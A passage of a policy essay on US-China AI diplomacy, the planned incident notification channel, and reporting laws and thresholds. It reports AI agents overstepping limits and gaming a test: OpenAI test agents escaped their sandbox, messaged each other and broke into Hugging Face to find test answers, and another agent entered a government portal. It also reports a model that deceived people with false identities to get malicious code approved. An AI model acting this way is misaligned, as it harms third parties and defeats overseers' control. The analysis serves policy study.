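# Can the United States and China Agree on AI Guardrails Without Slowing Their Race?

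## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, and what the dispute is about

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants to be ahead of the other. In September 2026 their governments nonetheless set up an official dialogue on AI's risks. They also agreed to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents (failures, thefts or misuses that could cause serious harm). Officials call such steps guardrails, a word that covers any arrangement between the two governments to lower the risk from AI, from a phone line to a ban. Specialists and politicians disagree about how much guardrails can achieve while both countries develop AI as fast as they can.

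According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and chief American negotiator, has mentioned the dangers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that nobody can control, and of cyber and biological weapons capabilities spreading to groups outside any government. Chinese President Xi Jinping has put more weight on misuse and on keeping AI under human control. These worries mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

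### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

On 15 November 2023, at a summit south of San Francisco, then-President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI. The announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), is two sentences long and contains no agenda. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again.

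The main explanation for the failure is that the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted of technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces this to a difference of purpose. The White House National Security Council and the State Department, which led for the United States, wanted a specialised channel for managing the technology's risks. Beijing seems to have viewed the talks as one part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier climate talks, and its science, planning, internet and industry agencies attended only in support.

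Later accounts differ on what the meeting was about. Brookings describes a discussion of military applications. The Center for International Security and Strategy (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the risks of AI, global governance and issues of mutual concern, and treats the meeting as the point when AI became a standing item between the governments. That reading is generous, since the dialogue met only once. The center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years after the meeting without official AI talks.

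That period did produce one agreement, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. But both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it.

Talks restarted under Donald Trump, who in May 2026 became the first US president to visit Beijing since 2017. Bessent announced during the summit that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping criminals and other non-state actors away from the most powerful models. He told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, that Beijing wanted to talk only because of that lead, and that he did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026,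 *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, but gave no date.

Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators took charge of the new dialogue in 2026. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical reason for the change, because the trade teams already met often and had a working relationship. The scholars also expected it to pull the AI talks toward trade questions such as export controls. The arrangement solves the problem of regular contact, but it does not by itself fix the shortage of matching expertise that hurt the Geneva meeting, because a finance ministry is not an obvious place to find people who understand how frontier models fail.

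### September 2026: the two texts

By September the subject had become urgent. AI researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from the American developer Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also describes two incidents from that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In the other, an Anthropic model invented false identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved.

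Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, at the start of four days of trade consultations in New York and Washington. China's Commerce Ministry later said that the two men had set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports call the November session the first, but by the ministry's count it would be the second. At the talks, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

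Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the US summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late the following night, and Xinhua published the official Chinese text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Each text has three sentences on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences in full, so the two versions can be compared line by line.

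| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next session | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
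| The incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The visible difference between the US and Chinese texts is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants "super intelligence" instead. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. When asked, Beijing's Foreign Ministry politely avoided adopting it, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two texts probably have the same scope, because Trump uses the term for all AI. In ordinary technical use, however, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, and an incident channel reserved for such systems would cover very little.

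The difference between "by" and "in" November is slight, and the Commerce Ministry's own phrase was "before the end of November". The verb in the last row matters more. Both governments promised to establish a channel, so by both accounts none existed when the leaders parted.

Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American version lacks a definition, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what kind of notification each government would give. The texts name no contacts and set no deadline for opening the line. They also don't require either government to report anything, since the two can "exchange views", as they agreed to do, without reporting an incident. Designs for filling these gaps exist, but the governments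 have not publicly chosen one. The Chinese text also contains a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and it is unclear which of the two lines would handle an accident with a military AI system.

The two governments also presented the same three sentences quite differently. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as a pathway to global governance and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. Xi told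 Trump in their talks that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity*. Xi's remark sounds like a complaint about American chip restrictions.

### Shenzhen, and what has happened since

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

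Xi and Trump produced no joint text on AI. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that the leaders agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). At APEC, he also declared that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to understandings with Xi. That seems the most likely reading, though he has not said so.

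The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding about war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of it, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would put a person into every decision an AI system makes in combat, including a drone's choice of target, while any army with a commander already satisfies the second.

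The American broadcaster VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding, so outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents had in mind, or whether Xi would call it an agreement at all. The Lima statement of 2024 is the stronger commitment on this point, although it covers only nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is doubtful if it binds either side, because keeping a person in military decisions slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Liao welcomed the leaders' understanding, but argued that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

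There is no public sign that the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the Shenzhen summit, and if so, the leaders kept the promise by talking about AI there. But the dialogue that the Commerce Ministry described is between Bessent and He, and neither government appears to have announced a session of it by the end of November. The ministry did announce, on the day of the summit, that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. The silence about AI is therefore not just official habit, although a private session remains possible.

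The incident channel is in the same state. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026), an article on a minor news site, noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. No later announcement seems to have supplied these details or declared the channel open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

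### Why both governments see a contest

American leaders treat the lead in AI as a form of security. Trump has repeatedly made beating China the top priority, and weeks before the September summit he asked American AI companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use in cyberattacks. If he is right, slowing down is itself a risk. Military competition adds to the pressure not to slow down, since a country whose forces can plan and react faster has an advantage that its rival can't easily counter in the middle of a war.

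Chinese officials describe the contest as imposed by Washington. According to the South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI Iron Curtain*, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued in June against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the world into rival spheres, and said competition and cooperation could coexist. But Beijing is competing too. Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July, and that Chinese commentators believed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its advantage. In May, Bessent had said Beijing was interested in talks because the United States was ahead.

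The suspicion extends to safety warnings. When heads of American AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for tighter regulation in September, Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reported both reactions and found that the rhetoric had cooled by the time of the summit. Still, a proposal to slow down is harder to advance when each government suspects that it serves the other.

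The main instrument of this rivalry is American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips, the tools for making them, and computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls matter because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the best of them. Exporters need a government licence to sell the restricted chips. In November Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own supply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented computing power, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Chinese commentators often argue that the controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency.

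### Telling, sharing and limiting

Guardrails between rivals come in three levels, which ask for increasingly large concessions.

Telling means that one government promptly notifies the other when something has gone wrong, as it would through the incident channel. This doesn't change what either country builds, but it requires a government to admit a failure to its main competitor, perhaps within hours and before it knows the cause.

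Sharing means that the governments exchange methods for making AI safer, such as ways of testing a model before its release. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices and the protocol he described in May are both examples. But knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can also help someone produce it.

Limiting means that the governments accept bounds on how they use AI or on what they develop. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons limits use but not development, as does the military understanding that Bessent described, if it exists in a form that both presidents would recognise. The public record of the talks from 2023 to November 2026 contains no commitment by either country to train a smaller model, wait longer before releasing one, or stop at any level of ability. Such a commitment would be strategic restraint, which means deliberately developing or deploying AI more slowly or less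 widely than one could, for the sake of safety or stability. It would also raise the problem of verification, since each government would want proof that the other was keeping its word.

People on all sides also use the phrase "slowing competition" in two senses. It can mean lowering the pace, so that powerful systems arrive later everywhere, or changing who is ahead. Suppose an American laboratory will reach some dangerous ability in January and a Chinese one in August, a lead of seven months. If both stop work for a year, the ability arrives a year later and the lead is still seven months. If only the American laboratory stops for a year, the Chinese one gets there first by five months, and the ability arrives only seven months later than it would have. If export controls delay the Chinese laboratory by three months, the American lead grows to ten months, but the ability still arrives in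 January.

If the two governments agree to a common ceiling, the leader reaches it and waits while the follower catches up, so the lead disappears even though both obeyed the same rule. A treaty can therefore set equal terms and still disadvantage one party much more than the other. This worry is behind much of the American resistance to limits. Trump asked companies not to slow down because he was concerned about the lead.

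Telling and sharing look compatible with a race at full speed, which is a large part of their appeal to both governments. They may not be if, for example, a report about a failed model gives the rival a technical clue, or if having a hotline makes leaders more willing to run risks. The deeper disagreement is about whether telling and sharing can lower the danger much by themselves. Those who think they can are content to leave the race alone. Many of those who think they cannot want limits on development, and must explain how the two governments could agree on limits that neither would see as favoring the other.

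## How an AI incident notification channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure for the incident channel, but any version would have to follow much the same steps. A company notices that something has gone wrong with one of its AI systems and tells its own government. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report to the other country and, if so, send a message. Technical staff on both sides then exchange what they need to contain the damage, and the two governments review what happened some weeks later. Most of the weak points seem to come before the governments contact each other, in company habits and domestic law.

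### The IAPS designs

The most developed public proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh, recommended a dedicated line for urgent notifications. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. One example is the theft and uncontrolled spread of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Another is a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

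The channel would carry only technical facts. Neither government would have an enforceable duty to use it, and officials would not use it to assign blame, swap intelligence or argue about AI policy. Attacks that are clearly the work of a state would go through other channels. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the line, because political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily, and they want staff to use it regularly in quiet periods so that it works in a crisis. They argue for a new line partly because the people on existing lines lack the expertise to judge an AI failure, and because the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

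A three-tier framework would govern when and how officials use the channel. It draws on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum's definitions appear in a set of NIST workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in all directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event, and incident response is dealing with that event. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation, and their channel would be voluntary.

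In September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed making the notification line part of a larger standing body. That body would agree on shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up the notification procedure and hold consultations after an incident. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

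Godek and Elmgren model the channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They take it as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue about shared risks if meetings are regular, the agenda stays narrow and both sides see some practical value. A military model fits slightly awkwardly with the earlier preference for civilian hosts. But the proposal does cover military AI, since existing defence communication lines would handle its accidents in the physical world, such as one involving a drone. The September summit texts left open how military AI would be handled.

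### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how these designs might perform. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to get a true measure. It confined the AI agents to an environment without internet access, but they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. No human told them to do so. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes it as the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

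OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to about 10 to 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not say whose. An alert inside OpenAI went off on 19 July. On 20 July, investigators connected the alert to the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

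Now suppose that the agents had broken into a Chinese company that does the same work, on the same dates.

### Who notices first

OpenAI had some of the evidence for about eight weeks before it made the connection. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was, and the cybersecurity tests resumed a few days later. Hugging Face could see the harm but not that its source was on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI had not seen the harm.

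This split is probably typical. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that for most kinds of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it does damage, and that developers have the least institutional incentive to report it. The paper treats this as a reason to make reporting mandatory. A legal duty would not have helped here before 19 July, though, because the company did not yet understand the incident.

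If the victim had been Chinese, officials in Beijing could have known about an attack by autonomous agents by 16 July at the latest, but American officials would have had nothing to tell them before 20 July. For at least four days, the Chinese government would have had to guess whether the cause was criminals, American intelligence or an accident. The most useful message at that point would have been a request from Beijing asking whether any American developer recognised the attack.

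The IAPS design has no obvious place for asking whose agents these are, because it rules out attribution and that question is the first step toward it. The design also excludes state attacks, but nobody can tell which attacks those are before working out where they came from. A rule that let either government ask about an unexplained AI attack without making an accusation would fix much of this. American officials would then have to ask every frontier developer to search its logs, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to make the developers answer.

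The reverse case is harder to judge. No Chinese developer had disclosed a comparable escape when KQED wrote about the incident in July, though KQED pointed out that this does not mean none had occurred.

### What a company must tell its own government

In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and has a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. China relies mainly on general rules for cybersecurity incidents. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) explains these rules, which have been in force since November 2025.

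| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | The department responsible for them and the police | 1 hour |
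| China, cybersecurity measures | Other network operators | Provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | 4 hours |

California also requires developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

The American deadlines did not apply to the July incident because it did not meet the definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. One requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The theft of a frontier model's weights qualifies only if someone is then injured or loses property. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer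 to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency services office, told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED attributed this to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not trying to provoke deception. They see the catastrophe condition as the bigger obstacle. New York's shorter deadline would not have changed the outcome, because its definition is the same.

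If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send California a report giving the date, the reasons the event counted, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state may forward such a report to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, but SB 53 doesn't require it to and sets no deadline. Because the incident channel belongs to the federal government, the fastest legal route from an American company to Beijing would pass through a state emergency office, or from January a state financial regulator, with no guarantee that the report goes any further.

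In practice, a federal official would more likely hear from the company directly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, also has voluntary agreements with the main American developers. This informal route worked in July because OpenAI chose to tell the authorities, but a company with more to lose could choose not to.

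On paper, the Chinese system is much faster. A provincial CAC office that receives a report of a "major" incident has one hour to pass it to the national office, so Beijing could learn of a serious attack on a Chinese company about five hours after the company discovered it. But these rules seem to be written for the operator of the damaged network. It is less clear whether they would require a Chinese developer to report that its own model had escaped and attacked a company abroad.

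China's AI-specific rules leave a similar gap. The 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and a standards body has issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* describes how the authorities are extending a four-phase framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to advanced AI, and finds that mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. The CAC also oversees the security assessments and registration that many AI services must complete before public release. These requirements give the regulator advance knowledge of products before launch, but would probably reveal little about a research model that stays in the laboratory, the kind that drove the July incident.

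Several people have proposed stricter duties. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to argue in writing, before release, that a system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. Reporting would not have to wait for casualties, but the proposal covers only systems already open to the public, so it too would have missed the July incident unless legislators extended it. Arnold and Llerena would cover non-public models and ask for reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous abilities or failed security, starting with a brief notice and adding details later. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI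 wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would still build the channel now because the risks are growing quickly and a negotiation takes time. That seems right, because a channel with patchy information is better than an improvised phone call. For some years, though, American officials may have less to share than their Chinese counterparts expect, and Beijing could mistake their lack of information for concealment.

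### Deciding whether an event crosses the threshold

Once officials have a report, someone must decide whether to tell the other country. Gomez and colleagues offer the most explicit procedure, a sequence of eight checks with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

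The sequence first drops events that AI did not help cause and those in fields that existing rules exclude, such as military use. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation even if nobody has been harmed: an AI system assisting with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, model weights leaving the developer's hands, and a developer losing control of a model. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

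For everything else, the assessors check whether the event shares a cause with earlier ones, so they can judge related small incidents together. They grade the harm on a five-level scale and escalate if it reaches one of the top two levels and is spreading across borders. They also ask whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. A near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere leads to an alert.

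Under this procedure the July incident would go straight to escalation, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It is less clear whether the incident meets the IAPS definition. Elmgren and Koh's list of subjects for the channel includes both loss of control and unintended cross-border effects, but their definition also requires an event that needs an urgent, large-scale response. The victim had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI identified its agents, so an official who preferred to keep quiet could reasonably have said that nothing urgent was left to report.

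Numerical thresholds would leave less room for that. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, would have governments report any AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000 or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The July incident might have passed the money threshold on repair costs alone. However, the proposal gives governments 48 hours from the incident to report it. That deadline would have passed by 15 July, four days before OpenAI's alert, so the 48 hours have to start when the incident is discovered.

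At the other extreme, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This is close to the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and to California's law, so officials in the two countries already have roughly similar ideas of what a catastrophe is. But the definition is a poor trigger for a warning line, which is meant to be used before losses reach that scale.

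A short list of plain facts that a company can confirm within hours would probably work better as a trigger for notification than a damage figure or a broad concept. Examples are "an AI system entered computers that its operator had no permission to enter" and "someone has copied a frontier model's weights". Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to define and prove, and neither government should have to do so before notifying the other.

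The choice of threshold also determines which incidents the channel ignores. Gomez and colleagues tried their procedure on ten documented or alleged cases and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The sample is small, and other assessors might have classified some cases differently. One clear case for escalation was a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The IAPS design would keep that case out of the channel because a state was behind it. This excludes one of the more likely kinds of serious AI incident between the two countries, but the exclusion is defensible because accusations of spying would soon take up most of the channel's traffic.

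The channel would also miss slow, widespread harms. In the same exercise, a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users qualified for escalation only after assessors grouped many small cases together. An emergency line for discrete events is poorly suited to such problems, and the routine meetings that Godek and Elmgren propose would work better.

Another question is who writes the definition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours an exchange on safety-incident reporting but has said, according to *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Elmgren and Koh suggest building a shared template from the existing schemes of the AI Incident Database, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to which China does not belong. Cai's objection would apply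 with some force to all three.

Chinese categories would cause problems for the United States. China's emergency guide for generative AI sorts incidents into ten types, and MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists "content security" breaches among them. In Chinese regulation that term includes politically forbidden output, which no American official would agree to report. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua has suggested starting from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Those headings are too broad to serve as triggers, but they have the advantage that neither government wrote them.

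### Who would be on each end of the line

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the channel, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of a centre that exchanges notifications about nuclear weapons, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could pair a diplomat with a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the CAC, which regulates AI and has close access to the top leadership. The CAC could also take the lead, which would involve technical staff sooner. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh advise that it take part only in its state capacity.

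Finding an agency with both the knowledge and the power to act is hard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both governments the people who best understand frontier models lack authority, while those with authority lack the means to evaluate the models. CAISI, the clearest case, has more experience testing these systems than almost any other American agency, but it cannot license or block a model, and companies take part voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had once worked at Anthropic. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency both want a larger role in overseeing frontier models. Beijing has at least as many agencies with a stake, but none clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

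Neither of the IAPS hosts is running the actual talks. Bessent leads them for the United States, and according to the Asia Society paper, his small Treasury staff is likely to struggle to coordinate the other agencies. If the Treasury also runs the channel, the first American to receive a warning about a runaway model could be a finance official. This is workable if the official has a standing instruction to bring in CAISI at once, along with the Energy Department for a weapons-related incident. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024.

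National AI safety institutes are another option, and the preferred one in the short policy proposal mentioned above. These would be CAISI and its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Their staff could use the same technical terms from the first call. But CnAISDA is still closer to a network of experts than to a government office, so a message from it might not commit anyone in Beijing.

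In the July example, the choice of host affects speed more than anything else. On 20 July, OpenAI knows that its agents broke into a Chinese company. It calls law enforcement, which will think first of a criminal investigation. The State Department's desk hears about the incident only if someone in law enforcement thinks to call, and no rule limits how long the government can take to decide whether to notify China. China's cybersecurity measures do set time limits for reporting between agencies, 30 minutes in one case and an hour in another. The United States could similarly require any federal agency that hears of an AI incident abroad to tell the channel's host within hours. This would cost little and would not require Beijing's agreement.

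### The message, the follow-up and the review

Even a short message on 21 July could have been useful. American officials could have told Beijing that agents under test at an American company had left their test environment, that they had been inside the Chinese company's systems between about 10 and 13 July, that the developer was shutting down the tests, and that no person had directed the attack. They could not have said then how far the agents got, because the investigation ran into late August. The procedure should therefore allow an incomplete first notice and later corrections, as SB 53 does with amended reports.

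OpenAI published much of this itself on 21 July, but only the government can give its own word that it had no hand in the attack. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the Tsinghua center, told The Straits Times that contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing would most want to know about intentions. A rule against discussing attribution should therefore let a government deny responsibility, even if the rule forbids accusations.

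Engineers from both sides would discuss the details in a follow-up. The Chinese victim would need to know what the agents had taken, whether any of them still had access, and which passwords or keys to replace. These are narrow questions, and answers within hours could limit the damage. The policy proposal would also include a "model card" describing the model involved. For an unreleased research model, this would give a competitor a lot of information that the victim doesn't need to secure its systems.

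Government staff could not answer even the narrow questions alone, because the records are on the company's computers. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the American proposal. Godek and Elmgren's industry subgroup would add it. In the July case, an engineer at OpenAI would have had to speak, directly or through CAISI, to an engineer at the Chinese company, and lawyers on both sides would have wanted to approve what they said. Agreeing in advance on what engineers may disclose would probably save more time than any improvement to the line.

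The review afterwards would be the hardest test of the arrangement, because Beijing would first ask what OpenAI knew and when. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident and published a report in August. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Members of Congress had demanded key records with little success, and California's attorney general had announced his own investigation.

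American officials at a joint review would therefore have had to rely largely on the company's account of why the tests resumed in July after the warning signs in May. The policy proposal would have a working group of developers from both countries conduct the review. That looks unrealistic for now, since on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their outputs. Ortega proposes a national agency that could inspect a developer's systems after an incident and order changes at every company with the same weakness. Such an agency would give American officials more than the company's account to bring to a joint review.

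## The case that guardrails can run alongside an unslowed race

The notification procedure does not require either country to train a smaller model or delay a release. Many officials and researchers who support guardrails see this as an advantage. They think the two governments can compete as hard as they like and still make a disaster less likely, because most disaster prevention is separate from the work of getting ahead.

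Treasury Secretary Bessent makes the claim most bluntly. When CNBC asked him on 20 November how the United States could limit military AI together with China and also win the race, he said the issue had "two very different" components (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." The other was the understanding with Xi on military decisions, which he called unrelated to competition. Trump took a similar position after Shenzhen, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

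On the most favourable reading, Bessent is separating the AI a country builds from how the country uses it. A country can train the most capable model and still require an officer to approve the strikes it recommends. That rule slows commanders somewhat but does not restrict laboratories, so if the race is about who has the best models, he is largely right. However, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Rivals can easily make a promise that nobody can check, so this agreement is weak evidence that more demanding guardrails would survive the race.

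Researchers have made the case with more care. Their versions differ in emphasis, but they share three premises:

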